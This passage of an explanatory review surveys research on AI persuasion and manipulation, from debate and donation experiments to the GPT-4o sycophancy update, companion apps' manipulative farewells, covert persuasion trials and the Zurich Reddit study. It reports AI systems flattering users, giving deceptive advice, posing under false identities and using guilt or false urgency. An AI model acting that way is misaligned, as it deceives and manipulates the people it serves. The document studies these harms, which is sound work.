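After coaching, they used 54 percent more checkable facts per conversation and wrote 19 percent longer messages. They became about one point more persuasive, which could easily be due to chance.

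Slowing the AI down made much more difference. A debater's reply averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI's averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly. In one condition the researchers therefore delayed the AI's replies and told it to keep them short. Models don't follow word limits reliably, so each day the researchers gave them a new target length ℓ:

ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

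E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the conversations already collected. If the debaters averaged 51 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of the conversations, its target for the second half was (51 − 30) / 0.5, or 42 words.

Under these limits the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of just under two points. The AI still had slightly more opportunity to argue, because its conversations averaged 6.4 turns and the debaters' averaged 4.7. So with roughly equal amounts of text, a 2026 model was about as persuasive as a very good human debater, and its lead without the limits came from being able to write far more.

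### Donations, and what remained months later

People may tell a survey that they agree with something and then not act on it. In the fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues gave 2,888 people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for that charity. Compared with a control group, Claude Opus 4.6 raised donations by 21 pence per person and the canvassers by 7 pence.

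The AI's increase in donations over what people gave anyway was therefore more than three times the canvassers' increase. This ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from about 1.5 to 11.6 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than setting up a monthly payment, which is what charities usually want from canvassers.

In September 2026 the researchers contacted everyone again. Among the 2,782 people who re-rated a policy, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. When the people from the charity study got another pound, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

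### Persuading people of wrong answers

Nobody can mark an opinion about a policy as right or wrong, so these experiments can't show whether people ended up better or worse informed. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a quiz instead. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers to ten two-option questions. While they decided, a persuader chatted with them and argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others. The persuader was either a human, who earned money for succeeding, or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

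| Who advised the quiz taker | Correct when the persuader argued for the right answer, percent | Correct when the persuader argued for the wrong answer, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4 | 55.1 |
| Paid human persuaders | 78.0 | 62.4 |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 percent right. Deceptive advice from Claude lowered scores by 15 percentage points, and deceptive advice from humans lowered them by 8. Deceiving people this way is manipulation by any ordinary definition, although the researchers had told the persuaders to do it. Claude's advantage over human persuaders was larger in deceiving people than in helping them, partly because quiz takers already followed truthful advice from humans about 85 percent of the time, which left little room for improvement.

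On the first question, people followed Claude about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human, but the gap narrowed by about one point per question. It narrowed mainly on questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed confident in the right answer despite Claude's arguments, they followed its later advice less often. Their trust in human persuaders didn't fall in the same situation. Liu and colleagues infer that people learned to trust the model less once they had noticed it was wrong. Quiz takers can notice this because they know some of the answers, but someone taking advice on a pension or an illness may never find out that it was wrong.

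In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 was not significantly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was better at deceiving people. The comparison is weaker because the human persuaders came from the earlier experiment.

### Voters and political issues

Two large studies from 2025 measured how far AI could move political opinions. In one of them, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues' *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a model argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 US presidential election. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with the model, which was told to be respectful, use facts and fit its arguments to each person's stated preferences (Vargiu and Nai, *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, 2025).

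According to AIhub, the model arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the one arguing for Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. In similar experiments before elections in Canada and Poland, opposition voters shifted by about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard a great deal about both candidates. PsyPost reported in *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters* that about a third of the initial shift remained when the researchers contacted people again weeks later.

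*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. The conversations typically shifted people's views by about 9 points. When the researchers combined the most persuasive model, instructions and training, they estimated a shift of 16 points on average and 26 among people who had disagreed at first. Among people who talked to GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

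Conversations were also more persuasive than a 200-word message that people only read, by 41 percent with GPT-4o and 52 percent with GPT-4.5.

The study also used a model with web search to check 466,769 factual claims that the persuading models had made. The checking model's ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, and it rated 81 percent of the claims as accurate. The settings that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. For example, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o became more persuasive when told to concentrate on information, but only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. In the most persuasive combination of settings, about 30 percent of claims were inaccurate.

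### Facts, confidence and personal details

In the 2025 study, Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight sets of instructions. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Two methods designed around the listener did worse than the simple instruction. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. The other was deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's experiences and listens without judging.

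The 2026 experiments support the same conclusion. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed-down AI made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims predicted 89 percent of the variation in the groups' persuasiveness. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant difference in persuasiveness between people and models.

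This is good evidence that volume matters, but it is less conclusive about why, because nobody varied the number of claims while keeping everything else the same. Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies also gave people more time to think of objections and made the AI seem less understanding and less enjoyable to talk to, though the largest drops were in how strong its arguments seemed and how much people felt they had learned. A long list of facts might persuade people because each fact adds a little, because one of them happens to suit the listener, or because a long list looks like a strong case.

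Claims don't have to be true to persuade people. In the 2026 experiments, people's suspicion that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were inaccurate. But lying doesn't seem to help. When researchers in the 2025 study told one model to make up information, it made more false claims and became no more persuasive. In Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, David Rand, who worked on both 2025 studies, says that lies are not "more compelling than truth". A model that has to produce dozens of supporting facts probably runs out of accurate ones and starts including inaccurate ones.

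Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's confident language also made it more persuasive. Claude used words such as "completely" and "totally" more often than human persuaders did, and this accounted for part of its advantage in their analysis. Hackenburg and colleagues looked for the same effect in their 2026 study and did not find it. Their models used fewer such words than people did and were still more persuasive. Confidence may matter more in a quiz, where a stranger's certainty is a clue to whether they know the answer.

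Many people have worried that AI will use personal data to work out how each person is most easily persuaded. The best-known evidence comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), an experiment with 900 people in short online debates. When GPT-4 was given facts about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, the odds that the opponent would agree with it more after the debate were 81 percent higher than when the debate was against a person.

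That result compares a model that has personal data with a human. Measuring what the data add requires comparing the model with and without them. The original article reported a significant difference between the two, but Salvi and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2026) withdrew that finding after the researchers found a calculation error. The corrected estimate is that personal data raised the odds by 49 percent, with an uncertainty range from a 3 percent decrease to a 128 percent increase. The experiment was too small to establish whether personal data made the model more persuasive.

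Larger experiments suggest that personalising messages has a small effect. The 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal information, including training models on it, and found an average gain of 0.4 points, with no method gaining more than one. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 wrote in the language of the reader's own political party, but this made no significant difference overall. Readers could tell which party the model was imitating only 46 percent of the time, so the imitation may have been poor. Even so, GPT-4's messages matched or beat those of professional political consultants.

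In all of these experiments, the model had fairly little information about each person, such as a few demographic facts and a sentence or two about their views. An assistant that has helped someone for a year has much more information. A model given no personal data can still adapt to what the person types, so the experiments measure the effect of extra data, not whether adapting to a listener helps.

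### MindGames

*Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) introduces MindGames, a game that a persuader can win only by adapting to the other player, the target. The two discuss three policy proposals, and the persuader wants the target to choose proposal A. The persuader knows all the facts about the proposals, while the target knows only some. The persuader may leave facts out but can't lie.

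In one version, the proposals concern AI policy, and the target likes public trust and dislikes fast development. Suppose each effect the target likes adds 1 point and each one it dislikes subtracts 1. The target initially knows only that C raises public trust, so it prefers C. It doesn't know four other facts: A slows development, C speeds it up, and B both slows development and raises public trust.

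| Proposal | Value to the target at the start | After the facts about A and C | After all four facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The persuader wins by revealing the facts about A and C and withholding the one about B. Revealing only the fact about A leaves A tied with C. Revealing everything makes the target choose B, so the persuader loses by giving the target as much information as possible, even though that works well on people in ordinary conversations.

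The first target was a simple program that always chose the best proposal based on the information it had. The persuader could see the target's information and preferences in the "revealed" condition, but had to ask about them in the "hidden" condition. The program answered questions truthfully but gave no information unless asked.

OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent of the revealed games, but in the hidden games it scored 11 percentage points below people and did not do significantly better than chance. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), Moore, Cooper and colleagues repeated the test with the newer model o3, then replaced the program it was persuading with people. In one version, these people played a character with assigned preferences. In the other, they had their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey.

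| Target | Hidden: people, percent won | Hidden: o3, percent won | Revealed: people, percent won | Revealed: o3, percent won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29 | 6 | 22 | 65 |
| People playing a role | 34 | 51 | 35 | 66 |
| People with their own views | 37 | 43 | 54 | 94 |

When o3 tried to persuade the program, it could use a description of the target's mind when given one, but failed to obtain one on its own. It asked fewer questions than people did and revealed about twice as many facts. Similarly, the agents in EnactToM's household tasks often failed to notice what they or their teammates still needed to know.

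Against people, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it had to find out what the target wanted. In the hidden role-playing games, it asked only about 0.4 questions per game but won half of them. The facts it revealed would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of those games.

Moore and colleagues conclude that a model can persuade people without planning around their beliefs. The games show this, but not that o3 talked people into bad choices. In the role-playing version, people almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. Some told the persuader what they wanted without being asked. When two proposals were equally good for them, they could also choose the one the persuader preferred, whereas the program kept its first choice. So part of o3's success came from people's cooperation.

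The figures for people with their own views are also rough. The 94 percent comes from only 18 games, and the researchers had to exclude more than half of the games in that experiment because the target's first choice didn't match the preferences in the survey. o3's failure against the program also doesn't prove that it had no model of the target's mind. It might have planned badly over several steps, or the program's unhelpful replies might have disrupted its play.

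The results of MindGames and the large political experiments are consistent. Knowing the listener's mind helps when the persuader has to choose a few facts carefully, and o3 was poor at finding out what it needed to know. In ordinary conversation, a persuader can offer everything that supports its side, and the models persuade better than experts. They do this much as a leaflet does, except that they can also answer objections.

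### Eight weeks of covert argument

All the experiments so far had people discuss the subject on which the AI was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They built a working assistant with web search and voice, and recruited registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. The voters used the assistant for four weeks before the experiment began, to become familiar with it.

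The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group had an assistant with secret instructions to argue against the user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. The other two groups had an ordinary assistant. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

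The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved it by 0.36. Velez and colleagues illustrated these effects by treating a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month as a vote. Eight weeks of covert argument would have changed the result by 1 percentage point, which could be chance, and the open conversation would have changed it by 21 points.

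The 21 points are a share of people, unlike the 13 points in the tests against debaters. People answered on a five-point scale, and the open conversation moved them by 0.49. The scale spans four units, so this is about 12 points out of 100. The two studies therefore found nearly the same effect from one open conversation, although they used different countries, issues and models.

The covert campaign failed partly because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in that group had seen any mention of basic income. The researchers then added a news story about the economy and suggested topics for conversation, and by the end 60 percent had. They had chosen basic income because it relates to everyday subjects such as jobs and money, whereas questions about abortion made up only 0.04 percent of conversations.

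The rarity of arguments does not fully explain the small effect, though. The estimated effect on people who received an argument was still only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. The sentences about basic income totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one. If AI persuades by giving people a lot of information, it can provide little in a passing remark.

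The comparison also favours the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect within minutes, whereas many of the covert arguments were days or weeks old by the final survey. In the 2025 study of British political issues, more than half of the effect had gone after a month. If the open conversation's effect faded in the same way, it would still be several times as large as the covert campaign's.

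People in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased than the control group did, and they were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company whose assistant argued more often or more forcefully would probably persuade more people but also lose more users. The experiment tested a restrained form of covert persuasion on one topic, using only instructions to the model. It doesn't show what a model trained to persuade could do, or what would happen to people who regularly ask a chatbot for political advice.

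### Paid attention, polite answers and typed conversation

Most people in these experiments were paid to take part. Those who talked to the debaters and the AI models received about £12 an hour, which makes it easier to sit through 14 minutes on a policy they hadn't chosen to discuss. Outside an experiment, many would close the window. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues had already described this as perhaps the main limit on AI persuasion, and the results of the covert campaign support that view.

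People may also guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly, which psychologists call a demand effect. Someone who has just read forty facts in favour of a policy may feel that it would be rude or foolish not to shift their answer a little. Nature Asia (2025) notes that people in the voter experiments knew in advance that the AI would try to persuade them. The control group doesn't remove this problem, because people who chatted about gardening feel no pressure to change their minds about cars.

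Several results suggest that demand effects are not the main cause. AI still had a small effect after ten months, when few people would remember what a researcher had wanted. The donations cost people real money. Politeness can't easily explain AI's lead over human persuaders, since people should feel at least as much pressure to agree with a debater as with a model, and they didn't know which they were talking to. Demand effects could still inflate the immediate shift of 13 points, so the lead over people is the more trustworthy figure. Researchers can avoid the problem by not telling people that they are in an experiment, as in a study on Reddit whose participants never consented.

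In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of mistaken beliefs about economics. It persuaded them less when they thought it was politically biased. Most experiments give people no reason to suspect the persuader, an advantage that a campaign's chatbot would soon lose if people knew who ran it.

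The human persuaders also had to type. A debater who takes 95 seconds to write 54 words produces about 34 words a minute, while people usually speak at around 150. Speaking would remove much of that handicap, though a person would still have to remember the facts. The experiment also barred persuaders from pasting prepared text and from typing while the other person was writing, both of which a campaign worker could normally do. Models are weaker at hearing tone and at sounding human, so they might do worse on a telephone call than in a text chat.

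Hackenburg and colleagues tested only persuaders who were strangers to their listeners, and they did not test experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians. A friend or family doctor whom the listener already trusts may be more convincing with three points than a model with thirty-seven.

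## Manipulation observed outside the laboratory

Outside experiments, a chatbot can mislead people without anyone intending it, because its training rewarded answers that users liked. In other cases, the company behind the chatbot profits from the influence, or an outsider uses a model on people who don't know they are dealing with one. Observers can often read what the model wrote but seldom know what those people would have thought or done without it.

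### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy is agreement that pleases the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's own interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

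The problem seems to have come from how OpenAI trained the update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

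If people approve of agreement more often than disagreement, training a model on their approval will make it agree more. The model doesn't have to read anyone's mood to do this. Someone who writes that their boss is an idiot and that they are quitting tomorrow has already made clear what they would like to hear.

Before release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. But users in a small trial liked it, and OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, so it released the model. The trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured much the same approval that the training had rewarded.

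OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million, which is an upper limit on how many people encountered the update. This figure doesn't measure how many took bad advice from the updated model.

### How often models agree too readily

A year later, Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in Claude, a competing product. Anthropic sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and found about 38,000 in which someone asked what to do in their own life. A version of Claude judged whether Claude had been willing to disagree and had praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

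The grader found sycophancy in 9 percent of these conversations. The rate was 38 percent when people asked about spirituality and 25 percent when they asked about relationships. People asked about relationships far more often than about spirituality, and by these figures, conversations about relationships make up about 1,100 of the roughly 3,400 sycophantic ones.

In conversations about relationships, Claude usually had only one side of the story. It sometimes agreed that an absent partner was in the wrong, or helped someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness. Across all subjects, the rate of such sycophancy was 18 percent when people disputed what Claude had said and 9 percent when they did not. Claude may have been responding to their annoyance, but it could have done the same by noticing only their written objections.

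Anthropic used these patterns to train Claude Opus 4.7. In a test based on earlier failures, the model was sycophantic about relationships half as often as the previous version. The company graded its own product with its own model and acknowledges it can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new training.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models from several companies affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The researchers chose 2,000 posts in which the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. This choice fixed the human rate of siding with the poster at zero, which exaggerates the contrast, but the models still sided with the poster in 51 percent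 of cases.

### Whether agreement changes what people do

Cheng and colleagues had 800 people talk to a model about a quarrel from their own lives. Those who talked to a sycophantic model came away about 25 percent more convinced that they were right, and about 10 percent less willing to apologise or make amends, than those who talked to a less agreeable one.

In related experiments with written scenarios, neither a warm, human style nor the belief that a person had written the reply made a significant difference, so the agreement itself seems to have been enough. But everyone in these experiments received advice, so the results can't show whether a typical chatbot leaves people worse off than brooding alone or complaining to a friend.

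*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared people who talked to an AI model before making a decision with people who decided alone. The 1,500 participants decided things such as how to invest money or how much of it to share with a stranger, and said beforehand which way they were leaning. The model was sycophantic, giving about sixteen arguments for a person's leaning for every ten against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it than people who decided alone. Of 249 researchers who made predictions about the result, 82 percent expected the model to push people further apart.

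Someone inclined to give a stranger nothing may not have thought of any reasons to share, but a model that flatters this person still mentions a few. Conlon and Schwardmann also suggest that people are used to flattery from chatbots and allow for it. When the researchers told the model to be even more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but they still ended up no further apart than people who had no chat.

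Both sets of results may be right. A model can supply useful facts about an investment, but its only information about a quarrel is what the user has told it. Cheng and colleagues found that people preferred the sycophantic model, and argue that companies therefore have little reason to change it, but Conlon and Schwardmann found that people enjoyed the extra-sycophantic model less than the ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and saw no rise in sycophancy over time. Perhaps people like about as much agreement as chatbots already give them.

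Rare but serious cases may not show up in an average effect. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated tools to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the user might lose touch with reality or hand over personal judgements to the model. They found a severe risk of distorted beliefs in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude agreed with elaborate stories of persecution or told users they had a grand spiritual identity.

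The rate is low, but Conlon and Schwardmann put ChatGPT's weekly users at a billion. If one in ten thousand had such a conversation in a given week, that would be 100,000 people.

Sharma and colleagues mostly measured risk, because a transcript rarely shows what the user did next. In some conversations, however, people had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, or regretted sending a message it had written for them. Among conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk were more likely than usual to get a thumbs-up. Training on such ratings, as OpenAI did in April 2025, could therefore make these conversations more common.

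### Companion apps and the long goodbye

Companion apps let people talk to an AI character as a friend or partner. Many earn money from advertisements, subscriptions or extras, so they benefit when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. They did this 200 times for each app.

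Five of the apps together gave manipulative replies to 374 of 1,000 farewells, or 37 percent. The rate ranged from 13.5 percent for Chai to 59 percent for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, which is designed for wellbeing, gave none.

The researchers then tested such replies on people. In one experiment, 1,161 people talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In another, 1,137 people read a goodbye and a reply, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

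| Reply to the goodbye | Share of the apps' manipulative replies, percent | Average number of messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.2 | 46 |
| Complains that the user is leaving already | 34 | 1.0 | 48 |
| Claims to need the user | 21 | 0.9 | 70 |
| Demands an answer | 20 | 1.5 | 60 |
| Has "one more thing" to say | 16 | 3.6 | 43 |
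| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 13 | 1.6 | 74 |

The promise of one more thing kept people in the conversation for 98 seconds on average, compared with 16 after a neutral goodbye. It worked through curiosity, not enjoyment, and didn't make people more likely to want to quit. A company that watched only for complaints would miss the most effective tactic. The clingy and possessive replies also kept people typing, but often out of annoyance or politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, three-quarters of the people repeated that they were leaving.

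The chatbot did not need to understand the person for this to work. The researchers had written the replies in advance, and the promise of one more thing worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The right moment, when someone says goodbye, is also easy to spot. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 phrases to find farewells in real conversations with three chatbots, and people said goodbye between 12 and 23 percent of the time.

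Since GPT-4o played the user, the audit shows how the apps respond but not how many real people have stayed longer because of these replies. It also can't show that the companies planned them. A model trained on a lot of romantic fiction might play a possessive lover without being told to keep people online. A company that earns money from the extra minutes has little reason to correct this, though Flourish shows that an app can avoid it.

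### The states' lawsuits against OpenAI

US states have accused OpenAI of profiting from misplaced trust on a much larger scale. The Florida Attorney General's Office (2026) filed the first state suit on 1 June. Later that month, a group of state attorneys general demanded documents from OpenAI on subjects including user retention and sycophancy, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Goddard's *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (2026). Eight more states sued on 14 October. California sued in November, accusing the company of deceptive claims about safety, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026).

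Eight states suing OpenAI allege that the company made ChatGPT agreeable to win people's trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan violence (*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens*, 2026). Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents or friends (Fortune, *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'*, 2026).

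In response, OpenAI says that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wants to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers in August 2026, and Fortune notes that all the incidents in the suits may predate it. The states doubt that the new version is safer, and the watchdog group Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections don't work as intended.

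Much of the dispute is about intent. Florida alleges in its complaint that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to be sycophantic, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, while OpenAI describes the sycophancy as an unintended result of training. The company's internal documents might settle this. The complaint also cites an analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations in which the model told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no". This is weak evidence of sycophancy, because "yes" is the right answer to many requests, such as one to shorten an email.

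No court has yet tested these allegations. The eight October suits share the same counsel and contain large identical passages, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026) point out in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, so they are not eight independent investigations. Lawyers also choose the worst cases they can find. Those cases may be true, but they don't show how common such cases are or whether the person would have come to harm anyway.

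Even if the allegations are true, ChatGPT was not necessarily good at reading people. A teenager may confide in it because it is always available and never disapproves. A model that coaches a suicidal person may have failed to recognise the danger, and better social perception could then have helped.

### Fraud, influence operations and election advertising

In romance fraud, someone poses as a suitor, keeps up the affection for weeks or months and then asks for money. In conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues found a pattern that would suit a fraudster, although they don't describe it as fraud. Users had Claude write the full text of romantic messages over 50 to more than 100 exchanges. Claude also told them how long to wait before replying and suggested ways to manipulate the other person. The users seemed to send many of the messages with little or no change.

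Social perception might help a model commit fraud, because a model that works from the other person's replies can adapt to that person. But a fraudster would also gain a lot from being able to send fluent messages in any language, at any hour, to many people at once. AI's contribution is hard to measure because victims may never learn whether a person or a model wrote to them.

Influence operations are campaigns that hide who is behind a political message. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, mention threat reports of people using models to produce comments and fake personas for such campaigns, some of which failed to gain an audience. Models make it cheap to run many accounts, but the comments are of little use if nobody reads them. Even when people see covert arguments, the effect may be small, as it was in the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues. Threat reports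 cover only the operations that somebody detected, which may be the clumsier ones.

Campaigns also used AI to make advertisements for the US midterm elections of November 2026. A finished video can't respond to the person watching it, so the main advantages of AI here are speed and low cost. Such a video can also deceive people, for instance by showing a candidate saying something they never said. Counting the advertisements doesn't show how many votes they changed, because the same voters also saw news and ordinary advertising.

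### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. They award a "delta" to any comment that changes their mind. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly posted comments there that models had written. The researchers' own summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), compares three kinds of comment:

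- Generic comments responded only to the post.
- Personalised comments also used the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from their last 100 posts and comments.
- Community-style comments came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

For each post, the software produced 16 drafts and a model chose the best one in a knockout tournament. Personalised comments earned a delta 18 percent of the time, generic ones 17 percent and community-style ones 9 percent. If the three groups were about the same size, roughly 70 people awarded a delta to a comment without knowing a model had written it.

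This is a direct test of whether knowing who the other person is helps. The profile added about one percentage point, which could easily be chance. The generic comments could still respond to how each person had argued, so the result doesn't rule out a benefit from understanding the post.

Ordinary users' comments earned a delta only 3 percent of the time, but that comparison is much less reliable. The researchers randomly assigned posts to the three kinds of AI comment, whereas human commenters chose what to reply to. The human figure also includes hasty replies, and few commenters would have written 16 drafts first. The researchers also had to discard 583 of their 1,061 posts because they were later deleted.

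The models also made false claims about who they were, which is manipulation by deception whether or not it changed anyone's mind. They posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

Jaidka and Ahmed analysed 1,532 of the comments, which Reddit had allowed the forum's moderators to release. They found that 43 percent claimed a personal identity or experience. They also report that 46 percent targeted an identity, but their definition is broad enough to include a general remark about teenagers. The archive doesn't show which comments were personalised, so nobody can use it to tell whether the false identities made the models more persuasive.

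The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025. The university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's top lawyer called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", and the university said the results would remain unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The success rates therefore come from a short summary the researchers wrote before the experiment ended.

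## What the evidence implies for manipulation risk

People who worry about AI and manipulation often reason roughly like this:

1. AI can read people well.
2. Whoever reads people well can manipulate them.
3. So AI poses a large risk of manipulation.

This fits everyday experience, since good con artists seem to know what their victims want and fear. But even if both premises are true, they show only that AI could manipulate people. The size of the risk depends on whether anyone uses the ability, how many people are manipulated and how much it harms them. AI might also be able to manipulate people without reading them, so the conclusion could be true even if the premises are false.

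### Whether AI reads people well

AI reads people well mainly in text. Models beat the average test-taker on written tests of emotional intelligence, but the audio models that Chen and colleagues tested picked up little from tone of voice. Agents sharing a simulated house often failed to notice what a teammate needed to know. Newer systems may have closed some of these gaps.

Most are also tests of whether a model can tell what people typically feel, or what a character in a story believes. A manipulator who relies on reading people needs to know about one particular person, such as which debt worries them most. OpenAI's o3 was poor at learning such details in MindGames, the game in which a persuader chooses which facts to reveal.

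### Whether manipulation requires reading people

Reading someone well isn't enough to manipulate them. A nurse who notices that a patient is terrified will usually try to calm the patient. Manipulation also doesn't require reading someone well. A scripted promise of "one more thing" kept people talking to a companion chatbot, and models change political opinions largely by supplying a lot of information.

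Someone who checks thirty accurate facts and changes their mind has been persuaded, not manipulated, so the large opinion shifts in persuasion experiments don't measure manipulation. But supplying information also works when the claims are false, and people in those experiments rarely noticed false claims. In Liu and colleagues' quiz, Claude's deceptive advice made people do much worse than they did alone, although Claude knew almost nothing about them.

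Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested manipulation more directly in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026). They used the company's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two made-up food supplements. They then either discussed the choice with the model or read a set of cards, both of which favoured one side. Afterwards they could act on their choice, for example by signing a petition or staking part of their bonus.

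The model had a hidden goal in every conversation. In half of them, it was also instructed to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to guilt or fear, false promises and false urgency. In the other half, it was instructed not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, the model used manipulative techniques in 30.3 percent of its replies when instructed to, and in 8.8 percent without that instruction. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's views or actions on policy. Both did better than the cards on three of the four measures. In the finance task, the manipulative version was better on only one measure, strengthening views that people already leaned towards. Health was the exception, as only the manipulative version made people switch sides more often than the cards did in that task.

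People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned another group or made them doubt the world around them. These are only correlations, and a model might appeal to guilt because someone is already resisting. The measure of success also counts every change towards the hidden goal, whether fair argument or manipulation caused it. The results therefore don't establish how well manipulation works, but they do show that adding more of it often made little difference.

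### What follows for safeguards

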